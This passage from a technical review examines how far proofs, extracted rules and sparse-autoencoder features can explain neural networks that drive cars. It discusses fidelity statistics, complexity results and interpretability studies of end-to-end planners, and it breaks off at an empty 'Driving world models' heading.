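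### Proofs about the network itself

A solver can sometimes prove a property of the network without a surrogate. This is difficult for camera images because nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels, and because the networks may have millions of units. Cheng and colleagues tried to solve both problems together in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019). They tested their approach on an Audi network that uses camera images to predict the next waypoint and the direction the car should face. The network was meant as a backup to a conventional perception system.

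A small classifier learned to recognise right-hand bends from the activations in a layer near the network's output. A solver then searched for activations that the classifier would label "right-hand bend" but that would make the network suggest steering far to the left. The solver could ignore the earlier layers, which made the problem much smaller.

The solver also needed limits on the possible activations. Cheng and colleagues recorded the activations' ranges on training images from a section of the A9 motorway in Germany, and in some cases also the differences between neighbouring units. They assumed that activations on the road would stay within these limits. A monitor in the car has to check this assumption and warn if it fails.

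Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in such a bend, and suspected that the network itself was the cause. The paper does not give the size of the Audi network, and the solver analysed only its last layers, so the result does not show that solvers can handle a complete network of that kind.

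The proof also depends on the classifier always being right. If it misses some right-hand bends, the solver does not check them, and the guarantee is only statistical. The classifier failed for some properties. One that Cheng and colleagues trained to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that the network did not need for its output.

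Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, analysed whole networks, but much simpler ones. Their networks steered a simulated car in CARLA from camera images at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h). The researchers trained two for a highway and two for an arterial road. In each pair, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun.

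At points along each road, the team took two images from exactly the same position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, for example. They then blended the images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear),

where s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). A test drive covers one value of s, but a proof can cover all of them. The method, bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer can produce. If an input lies between 0 and 1, for instance, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and this range becomes the input to the next step. The final range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. The team divided s into 16 intervals to keep the ranges tight.

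The car had 67 cm of room on each side within its lane. From this, Ghalan and colleagues calculated that it could tolerate a lasting steering error of about 0.84°. They certified a network for a condition if the condition could not change the network's steering by more than this on average over the route, even if s differed at every point. The table compares the proofs with test drives in the full condition.

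| Network | Units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed training | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear training | 50,944 | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
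| Arterial, mixed training | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The proof and the drives gave the same result in ten of twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. Each calculation took only minutes. The single certificate for the arterial road, which covers low sun, is less reassuring than it appears. The car used its full 67 cm margin in low sun, but stayed within 30 cm of the centre at night, when it had no certificate. This can happen because the certificate limits how far the steering departs from the network's steering in clear conditions, which may already be imperfect.

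Averaging over the route can also hide a local failure. If fog shifted the steering by ten times the tolerance at five of the 133 points on the arterial road and had no effect elsewhere, the average shift would be only 38% of the tolerance, and the network would pass. Yet by the researchers' formula, a shift of ten times the tolerance would use up the car's margin in about 0.6 seconds. They chose the average because judging each network by its worst single image had rejected networks that drove well.

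Checking only full-strength fog and low sun would have missed two cases where the calculated error exceeded the tolerance. For the arterial network trained in clear conditions, the error was 69% of the tolerance in full fog but 101% in fog at 41% strength. For low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate errors explain why the car left its lane, but the test drives used the full conditions, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. They have not yet driven the intermediate conditions and describe this evidence as preliminary. The intermediate conditions are blends of two images, which may affect a network differently from real light fog. The team had already abandoned a fog formula that produced realistic images because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog.

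Extraction is still useful alongside these proofs because a solver checks only the properties that people think to state, and a failed proof gives little indication of what the network has learned. The two approaches can support each other, as when Prophecy's patterns shortened proofs about ACAS Xu. Cheng and colleagues' proof depends on a classifier that reads the network's internal activity, which is the same kind of interpretation that extraction needs.

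### Driving models that give reasons in words

Vision-language-action models are end-to-end driving models that take in images and text and produce driving actions and text. They can follow a passenger's instructions and generate text explaining why the car is slowing down. A reviewer might hope these explanations make rule extraction unnecessary.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for one of these models, SimLingo, which drives in CARLA using only a camera. They examined nine driving situations, including overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, and asked what could go wrong if the car obeyed an instruction, such as a passenger's request to reverse while someone is standing behind the car. From this they developed two reusable argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation. One supports the claim that the car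 rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones.

The hazard analysis includes commentary on the driving situation as one of SimLingo's five functions, but the two templates cover only instructions. Yu and colleagues leave explainability to future work and do not test whether the reasons given in the commentary match what determines the car's path. The study therefore gives reviewers no reason to treat the commentary as evidence about the driving.

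A model's explanation may not match how it chose its path, because the sentence and the path are separate outputs. The model can learn to produce sentences that sound right to people while choosing its path from other features of the image. In one clip from the NVIDIA trial, the planned path near a stop signal depended heavily on brightness. A model that behaved like this could still output "I am stopping for the signal".

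Engineers could test a stated reason much as they would test the rule about white stripes. If the model's output gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing, they can remove the cyclist from the scene and see whether the car still slows. They can also change something that isn't part of the stated reason, such as the brightness, and check that the path stays the same. They would need to repeat these tests across many scenes, since the stated reason may be true in one scene and false in the next.

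Supporters of extraction can argue that even a true sentence, like a local rule, explains only one decision and so cannot replace a set of rules for the whole network. The sentences have an advantage when the input is a camera image, because they can mention a cyclist directly, whereas an extraction method first has to find something inside the network that corresponds to one.

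## How far extracted rules can be trusted

An extracted rule can mislead a reviewer if it is not true of the network. The usual evidence for a rule is its fidelity to the network, measured on a sample of inputs. A wrong rule can still have perfect fidelity on that sample, as in the small braking network.

### A perfect score with a case missing

Suppose a network brakes when the gap is short and either the lead car is slowing or the next lane is occupied. Engineers record its behaviour for every combination of these three inputs except one, in which the gap is short, the lead car is not slowing and the next lane is occupied. In the seven recorded combinations, the network brakes exactly when the gap is short and the lead car is slowing. A tree learner therefore extracts the rule "brake if the gap is short and the lead car is slowing; otherwise do not brake", since adding the next lane would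 not improve the fit. The rule agrees with the network on the whole recording, so its fidelity there is 100%. Over all eight combinations, its fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%, because it fails to brake in the unrecorded one.

That failure would be real in a car driven by this rule, but it is a false alarm if the rule only describes the network, as with the extracted tree in simplified Pong. A recording that instead lacked the network's one mistake would do more harm to a review. The network makes this mistake when the gap is short but it does not brake, because the lead car is not slowing and the next lane is free. Without that case, the learner would produce the rule "brake if the gap is short", which hides the mistake but again has a measured fidelity of 100%.

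Real recordings lack some situations mainly because those situations are rare. If a situation appears in one in 10,000 independent samples, a set of 20,000 samples has a 14% chance of missing it entirely. Even if it appears two or three times, the learner may ignore it. For example, the method in *Bern2Edge* (2026), which converts networks into rules for small devices, keeps a rule only if it covers at least five samples.

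### From fidelity to disagreements per hour

A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so rules with 99% fidelity differ from the network on about 360 of them. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as braking a tenth of a second earlier. But all 360 could also fall in a single 36-second stretch in which the network carries out a manoeuvre that the rules do not describe.

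Disagreements can exist even if a test finds none. If N independent samples contain no disagreements, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths per mile. For 20,000 samples, that limit is 1.5 in 10,000, or more than five disagreements an hour. The table shows how much evidence a stricter claim would need.

| Fidelity | Disagreements per hour | Independent samples needed, with no disagreement |
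|---|---|---|
| 99% | 360 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 36 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 3.6 | 30,000 |
| 99.9965% | 1.3 | 86,000 |
| 99.999997% | 0.001 | 100 million |

The fourth row shows the fidelity that Farooq and Iqbal would have needed to extend their collision limit from the drones' trees to the original networks. At their average fidelity, the tree and the network disagreed on about 420 of their 20,000 validation samples.

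Independent samples are also hard to collect. At ten decisions a second, 20,000 consecutive decisions cover only 33 minutes of driving, and neighbouring samples are almost identical. Sampling once a minute would make the samples more independent, but collecting 20,000 would then take 333 hours of driving.

### Where the disagreements are

An average also does not show where the rules fail. Suppose the network brakes when the gap is below 22 metres, but the extracted rule sets the threshold at 20. They agree on an empty road and in a stationary queue, and disagree only when the gap is between 20 and 22 metres. A recording may contain few moments in this range, yet the car passes through it every time it closes in on slower traffic.

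*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measured a similar effect by fitting simple local models to a network around 50 points near its decision boundary, where its output changes from one class to another. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, and 0 means no better than a constant answer. The average score was 0.74 overall but only 0.26 in the zone closest to the chosen points. That zone contained 4.3% of the test samples, so the poor agreement there barely affected the overall score.

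In the drone study, 68% of the disagreements occurred when at least three other drones were within communication range. If driving rules followed this pattern, they would be least reliable in dense traffic, where a reviewer most needs them. Farooq and Iqbal found few disagreements close to a collision, but this may not hold for another network.

### When conditions change

The 3/N bound applies only to the mix of situations from which the samples came. Suppose the combination missing from the braking recording makes up one in 20,000 decisions on country roads and one in 100 in dense city traffic. If the car moves from the country to the city, disagreements rise from about two an hour to 360, although neither the network nor the rules have changed. More samples from country roads would make the estimate for those roads more precise, but they couldn't be used to estimate the rate in the city.

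Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a surrogate on data outside its training range. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using data from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear formula to imitate the network. Within that range, the formula reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs. For the lowest-income tenth of the data, which was not used to train the network or fit the formula, it reproduced 29%. A linear formula is a cruder surrogate than a decision tree, so the size of the drop may be different for driving rules.

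For the highest-income tenth, the network's prediction error was almost 80% higher, but a reviewer who checked only fidelity would have missed the increase because the formula imitated the network as well as before.

A manufacturer can measure fidelity separately for each part of the operational design domain, such as night, rain and city traffic. As with crash statistics, this helps only if someone chooses the right divisions. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, acknowledge that their results assume the drones start at random positions, and that drones starting in a cluster could behave differently.

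### How hard it is to prove a rule

Sampling cannot rule out a disagreement between the extracted rules and the network, so a reviewer might ask for a proof instead. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analyses how difficult this is for networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A rule has the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one", and it holds only if it is true for every possible input.

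Wurm proved that checking such rules is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is co-NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

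One of the two parts of Wurm's proof shows that a false rule has short evidence against it. This evidence lists which units are on and which are off for some input that breaks the rule, together with the conditions that input meets. Once these settings are fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly confirm that they have a solution. Finding the right settings is hard. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 91-digit number, although many cannot occur.

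Wurm shows that the problem is as hard as any in its class by converting 3SAT logic puzzles into networks. A 3SAT puzzle consists of statements such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every statement is true. In the network, each input stands for a letter, and each statement has a unit that reaches 1 if the statement is true. For a puzzle with 50 statements, the output unit adds up these values, subtracts 49 and replaces any negative result with zero, so the output reaches 1 only if all 50 statements are true. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check every rule would also solve every puzzle fast.

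This result applies to the worst case. Solvers have proved useful rules about real networks within minutes, including the activation patterns that Prophecy found in an aircraft collision-avoidance network. But a manufacturer cannot promise that the next rule, or the same rule after the network has grown, will be as quick to check. Wurm also showed that two questions about a set of rules are at least this hard: whether any network could obey all the rules at once, and whether the rules leave the output undetermined for some input.

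### Rules that cannot fix an exact output

Another of Wurm's theorems would hold even with unlimited computing time. If a finite, consistent set of rules determines a ReLU network's output for every input, that output must be constant. If the output varies, some other network satisfies the same rules but behaves differently.

A network that chooses how hard to brake can illustrate the proof. For gaps between 10 and 20 metres, it brakes at 8 − 0.2 × gap, in m/s², which gives 6 at 10 metres and 4 at 20. A finite set of rules has a finite number of thresholds, so there is some range of gaps over which the same rules apply. For simplicity, the example assumes that this range is the full 10 to 20 metres.

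A second network could be identical outside this stretch but distort the gap inside it. It treats a gap of 15 metres as 17.5, shifts other gaps by less, and leaves gaps of 10 and 20 metres unchanged. At 15 metres, it therefore brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. The original network also produces each of these braking values somewhere in the stretch, and the same rules apply throughout it. Any rule that holds for the original therefore holds for the second network too, so the rules cannot be used to distinguish them.

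Extracted rules can still be useful despite this, because a reviewer seldom needs the exact output. Both networks obey the rule "if the gap is between 10 and 20 metres, brake at 4 m/s² or more", and this range may be enough for a safety argument. Rules can also be true within a limited region of inputs. Restricting the region makes the exact output recoverable only if the output is constant there, for example where the network always applies full braking, because the same distortion works wherever the output varies.

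The theorem also depends on the form of the rules. In Wurm's definition, one condition concerns only the input and the other only the output, so a rule cannot contain a formula that links them. The driving trees of Paleja and colleagues end in such formulas. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a finite list of rules such as "in this region, braking = 8 − 0.2 × gap" could describe it exactly, though the list might be far too long to read or even to compute. Wurm leaves open whether adding rules about direction, such as "a shorter gap never leads to weaker braking", would be enough to determine the output of some non-constant networks.

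The theorem appears not to apply to networks that output a class, such as "brake" or "do not brake". Wurm states several other results for both class and continuous outputs but does not extend this one to classes. The proof needs a region where the output changes gradually, and a class changes only in jumps. A simple counterexample is a network that outputs "brake" below 20 metres and "do not brake" above. Two rules describe it completely, except for the tie at exactly 20 metres, which needs a third. The theorem therefore matters most for networks that produce a steering angle or a planned path, as end-to-end driving models do.

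### Fidelity against size

Even where exact rules exist, they may be too long. Suppose a network brakes whenever the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, and the two distances vary evenly and independently between 0 and 100 metres. A single condition comparing them describes the network exactly. An ordinary tree, whose conditions each test one quantity, can only approximate this sloping boundary with steps. If it divides the gap into 25 equal bands and uses one threshold for the stopping distance in each, it disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs. Reducing this to 0.1% takes 250 bands, and 0.01% takes 2,500.

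Measured results show similar diminishing returns. Farooq and Iqbal varied the maximum depth of their trees, which is the largest number of conditions on any path:

| Maximum depth | End points per tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported | 91.2% |
| 12 | not reported | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,801 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,201 | 98.3% |

The last step more than doubles the size of the tree and gains 0.4 percentage points. By the exposure calculation above, a planner described by the largest tree would still depart from it about 600 times an hour.

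Larger rule sets are not always more faithful, however. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares a new extraction method with an older one on networks that classify items by their links to other items. On the Cora dataset, the new method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while the older one reached 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, the new method reached 99.9% with 31 rules and the older one 69.7% with 153. In *AtomEx* (2026), scorecards that imitate an image classifier had an average fidelity of 96.0% with one condition and 99.0% with six. The choice of features for the conditions can matter more than the number of conditions, as the comparison of gap and stopping distance also suggests.

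A rule set can also be short because it doesn't cover every input. On census data, the compact rule sets in *Bern2Edge* covered between 77.6% and 89.5% of the test samples, and larger sets covered between 89.9% and 95.8%. High accuracy on the covered samples is not evidence of accuracy on the others. A reviewer should therefore ask for fidelity, coverage and size together, since a developer can improve any one of them by making the others worse.

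### How many rules a reviewer can read

Experiments on readers have mostly used trees much smaller than these. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 end points. More than 90% found a tree with 4 end points easier to understand than one with 10. Larger trees took longer to read, but size had only a limited effect on how many answers were correct. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also found that more complex explanations slowed readers down without making them much less accurate.

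These results are encouraging only for a reviewer who wants to trace a single decision. A path through a tree with 1,801 end points may have 15 conditions, which anyone can follow. But to find a dangerous rule, the reviewer has to search the whole tree, which takes 30 hours for a single drone at one minute per end point. Piltaver and colleagues gave people several tasks, and the hardest was the one closest to this work, discovering something new about unusual cases. The number of end points also mattered most in that task, and the researchers urge caution in applying their findings to large trees.

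Other researchers have proposed limits, but with less direct evidence. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says that lists of more than about ten rules can become "surprisingly daunting to interpret". *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) allows at most 32 rules with five conditions each, citing research on how people make decisions. A few dozen short rules is therefore a reasonable working limit for someone judging the set as a whole, but it is not a measured threshold. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) acknowledges that counting end points is only a stand-in until researchers test pruned policies on users. The smallest rule set extracted from the simulated city car had 1,382 rules, more than 40 times the 32-rule maximum.

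Developers sometimes deal with the problem by showing only part of the tree. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors examine pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone end points. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extracted trees from networks that play video games and printed them cut to a depth of three, but reported fidelity and game scores for the full trees. Both are reasonable ways to present a large tree, but a reviewer who sees eight end points beside a fidelity of 98% may wrongly assume that the figure applies to the part shown.

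### Proving the rules

Proving each extracted rule removes the doubt about sampling, but a list of proved rules can still mislead. In the braking example, "brake if the gap is short and the lead car is slowing" is true for every input, although the engineers learned it from an incomplete recording. The error is in the words "otherwise do not brake". A solver that checks only the braking rule will pass it. To find the missing case, someone has to use the solver to check whether the network ever brakes when the rule does not apply.

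An input on which the rules and the network disagree can then be used to improve the rules. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes such a procedure for models made of many decision trees. A program reduces the model, searches for an input on which the reduced and original versions disagree, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists, so that the two versions give the same prediction for every input. For a neural network, each search may run into the difficulty that Wurm analysed, and the finished rules may again be too numerous to read.

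Partial proofs are more realistic. Prophecy, the tool of Gopinath and colleagues, can calculate how much of a dataset falls in the regions for which it has proofs, which is useful in a safety case. If proved rules cover 70% of recorded driving, the reviewer knows that the other 30% still depends on tests, although the 70% is only an estimate from a sample.

### Narrowing the claim

Another response is to narrow the rule's scope. The rule from the incomplete recording becomes exact, including its "otherwise", if it applies only when the next lane is free. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues generally that a simple surrogate can match a complex model more closely in a smaller region. This helps a reviewer only if the developer states the region. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which tests readable programs against parts of language models, distinguishes agreement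 on a set of examples from agreement over a whole bounded domain. A counterexample refutes the explanation only if it falls inside the domain; otherwise it shows a case that the explanation doesn't cover.

A restricted claim protects people on the road only if the vehicle can detect when it has left the region, which takes a monitor like the one Cheng and colleagues required for their motorway proof. The choice of region also matters. Some of the tree-reduction methods in the survey guarantee agreement only for inputs that resemble the data, and one also requires the original model to be highly confident. These limits make sense for compressing a model, but in a safety review the confidence requirement would exclude cases in which the network is close to changing its decision, including the 20-to-22-metre range in which the braking rules disagree.

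### Letting the rules drive

The last reply is to put the rules in control, so that nobody has to show that they match the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) give a detailed example from outside driving in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network could choose from 219 actions, most of which change how equipment connects at a substation. They then extracted a decision tree with 100 end points, using only situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so that quiet periods would not dominate the training data.

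The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and one of the network's top three in 99.9%. The 78.3% match is poor fidelity by the standards of the studies above. In 100 simulated periods of up to three weeks each, the grid ran to the end in 59 under the tree, 37 under the network and 3 when the controller did nothing.

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several explanations for how well the tree performed compared with the network. The network had not finished learning and chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. Concentrating on stressed situations may also have helped the tree. The task was also simpler than its 219 actions suggest, because two of them made up a large share of the network's choices. A network trained for longer might have outperformed the tree.

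The tree would have misled an engineer who read it to learn why the network acted as it did, even where the two chose the same action. The researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time to see how much each controller depended on it. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on which equipment was connected to which busbar, a shared conductor in a substation.

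The tree worked well despite its low fidelity, and fidelity is a poor guide to performance in general. In the same study, a forest of 100 trees agreed with the network in only 63.3% of situations but also completed 59 periods. In a simulated moon landing, Qian and colleagues extracted both a tree and a set of weighted formulas from one network. The tree agreed with the network more often (78.0% against 73.0%) but reached 45.6% of the network's score, while the formulas reached 198.4%. Rules that will take control therefore need their own tests in operation.

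Extracted rules also need their own safety case. In one simulated period, the power-grid tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree, and they call it a candidate controller that would still need hard limits on its actions and a cautious fallback. A vehicle driven by the incomplete braking rule would be worse, since it would fail to brake every time the missing case arose. But a reviewer could read the rule and ask why it leaves out the next lane.

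How readable such rules are depends on the task. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) found that a decision tree with at most 8 end points was enough to cross a small grid in a simple game, but that swinging up and balancing a pole took at least 128. That is several times the working limit for a readable tree, and the pole task is much simpler than driving through a junction.

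## Whether extraction can reach networks that drive from camera images

The networks that yielded readable rules took named quantities as inputs, such as the gap to the next car or the speed of another aircraft. A camera supplies only colour values, 786,432 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. A rule over these inputs might be "if the red value of pixel (212, 305) is above 143 and the blue value of pixel (213, 305) is below 90, brake". A solver might prove that rule, but no reviewer could compare it with traffic law or judge whether it is sensible. If the pedestrian in the image stood half a metre further left, thousands of values would change and a different rule would apply. There would also be far too many rules to read, as there were with DeepRED even for a very small network.

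In the KI Wissen survey's solid-line example, Wörmann and colleagues would avoid pixels by extracting rules only from the top layers, whose inputs have names that a rule can use. Many end-to-end driving models have no layer with such inputs, so researchers first have to find out what the activations represent. They can look for a chosen concept in the activations, or break the activations down into features and name these afterwards.

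### Looking for a known concept

A concept embedding is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to something people can name. To find one, engineers run images with and without the concept through the trained network and record the layer's activations. They then fit a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and detects the concept if the total is positive. The weights are the concept embedding. For example, if a classifier for three units has weights 2, −1 and 0 and a constant of −1, activations of 1.5, 0.5 and 4 give 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so it detects the concept. If the classifier also works on new images, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that later layers could easily use.

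In 2020, Schwalbe and Schels searched a network that classifies traffic signs for representations of the digits on speed-limit signs. They presented this as a minimal example to show that the analysis was feasible. They ultimately wanted to split a network at a layer with known concepts, so that engineers could check the two parts separately, much as they check the modules of a conventional system. Digits on a sign are much simpler than the street scenes a planner has to handle.

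This method finds only the concepts that people look for. Nobody could discover a detector's reliance on street lamps unless they had already collected pictures of street lamps. A successful classifier also shows only that the layer contains the information, which the network may never use. When a classifier fails, the layer may lack the information, as Cheng and colleagues suspected when their classifier for vehicles in adjacent lanes failed.

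### Breaking activations down into features

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, without needing a list of concepts in advance. This can help because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a car ahead adds 3 and 1 to the activations of two units, while a red light adds 3 and −1. The first unit rises by 3 in both cases, so it can't be labelled as a detector of either one. But the two directions, (3, 1) and (3, −1), are easy to tell apart, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to find such directions.

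Its first part, the encoder, turns the activations x into a list z of feature strengths. Its second part, the dictionary D, holds one direction for each feature. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives the reconstruction Dz. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss

L = ‖x − Dz‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the reconstructed ones. With no other requirement, the autoencoder could pass the activations through almost unchanged and leave them as unreadable as before. A sparsity constraint prevents this. The common "top-k" version keeps the k largest strengths and sets all the others to zero. In the example, k = 1 is enough for a scene with only a car ahead, but a scene with a car and a red light needs k = 2.

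Nothing in this training refers to cars or lights. People name the features afterwards by looking at the scenes that activate them most, and some features may not match anything that has a name.

### Inside GTRS and iPad

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both models score many candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output head for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights, while iPad's scoring focuses on the total. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where one set of activations represents both the scene and one candidate trajectory.

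They tested the models on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving. Its driving score combines measures of collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, traffic lights and progress, and a higher score is better. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder. With one inserted, the heads receive the reconstruction instead of the original activations, so a perfect reconstruction would leave the score unchanged. The table shows some of the versions tested on GTRS. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves.

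| Autoencoder | Features | Active at once (k) | Explained variance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| Top-k, used for the later tests | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.151 |

The archetypal version, which builds each direction by averaging recorded activations, preserved 87% of their variation but lost 71% of the driving score. Evidently the scoring depends heavily on details that make up a small part of the activations. The version with 128 features reconstructed more than the one with 64 but scored lower, so better reconstruction did not always mean better driving. The largest top-k version scored higher than the original model, so it must have changed some decisions. Motzkus and Bernhard report driving scores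 but not how often each version led GTRS to choose a different trajectory, a measure of fidelity that a reviewer would want.

They named the features by looking at the scenes that activated each one most, grouping features that were active together, and tracing the activity back to regions of the camera image. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and another to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. Another feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was highly active in a scene where a left turn was possible, but it counted against the trajectory that GTRS chose, which went straight on.

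The image regions can be misleading, because a feature may represent the weather, the lighting or the car's own speed. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is "generally not feasible". This is a serious gap for a safety review, since the feature behind a fault like the reliance on street lamps could be one that nobody has named.

### Switching three features off

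Engineers can set a feature's strength to zero in every scene and see how the driving changes. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with three features of GTRS. They chose the first because it negatively influenced several heads, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads.

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
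| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The driving score rose by 19%, to 13% above the score of the original model without an autoencoder. The car also made about 16% less progress, because GTRS now preferred more cautious trajectories. This is strong evidence that the features affect driving, and engineers changed the driving without retraining the model.

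The result is weaker evidence that anyone understands the features. The paper identifies these three by their effect on the scores and does not name what any of them represents, such as "car ahead". It also does not compare the result with switching off three other features, so part of the gain could come from a general shift towards caution. A developer can use such a result straight away, but a reviewer would learn only that something inside the original model had made it drive worse, without learning what it was.

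### The car ahead and the rear camera

Two of Motzkus and Bernhard's other findings would be more useful in a review. The first is that a "car ahead" feature influences the score for obeying traffic lights. They measured this by replacing the feature's strength with its average and recording how much each head's output changed. They attribute the influence to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often means a queue at a junction or a light. GTRS therefore relies partly on the car in front, not only on the light.

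A reviewer who knew this could ask for one test with a stationary car and no traffic light nearby, and another with a red light and no car in front. The second case is more dangerous, because the misleading clue is absent when the vehicle is first to reach the light. The benchmark figures would give no reason to run this test, since compliance with traffic lights was almost perfect. The model's traffic-light score is also at its maximum when a scene contains no light, so a high average gives little information about red lights. The influence measure averages the size of the changes and ignores their sign, so it does not show whether a car ahead raises or lowers the score.

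The second finding is that removing the rear camera's image did not change iPad's feature activations, and the researchers found no measurable influence of that camera on the model's predictions. They suspect the same may be true of other models trained on NAVSIM data. A safety case for such a car might rely on the rear camera to detect a fast vehicle before a lane change, and this finding would refute that argument. It would also complete one entry in the description of input variables that European manufacturers have to supply. An assessor could learn most of this without identifying any features, by covering the camera and comparing the planned paths. Checking the activations adds some assurance, because if they do not change, neither does the input to the scoring stage.

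### A planner with a single camera

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built a simpler planner and studied it in a similar way in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (October 2026). The planner receives one front camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds, and a route instruction to go straight, left or right. It generates 50 possible five-second trajectories and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Their autoencoder for the planner's last layer has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once.

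The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups contained 161 of the 384 features and corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes, although the autoencoder's training had not used the instruction as a label.

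This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner receives the route instruction as an input and the layer's features only had to preserve it. Most scenes also involve driving straight. The accuracies for the three instructions (99.8%, 92.9% and 86.4%) imply that always guessing "straight" would have been right in between 78% and 89% of scenes.

Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the features depend on the camera by running 9,000 images with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories (stationary and a steady 6 m/s). The image by itself accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and motion history alone. These shares would change with different motion histories, but the result is a reason not to assume that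 a feature of a camera-driven planner represents something in the camera image.

They also edited the images without changing the other inputs. In one scene, changing a green light to red strongly altered a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign in another scene shortened the path. These edits provide causal evidence that a record of past outputs cannot, as long as the editing software changes nothing else. The software sometimes made other changes. In one failed edit, it added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

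If a feature that responds to red lights also causes braking, then strengthening it by hand should make the planner brake harder. Gagvani and colleagues tested this for red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The direction of the change matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. Strengthening the feature that controlled braking most reliably made the planner brake harder, but that feature belonged to the group for fast straight driving, so few people would guess its effect from the group's name.

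All of these tests compared planned paths on recorded scenes, so an altered plan never changed what the car encountered next. It is still unknown how the features behave when each decision affects the next.

### Driving world models

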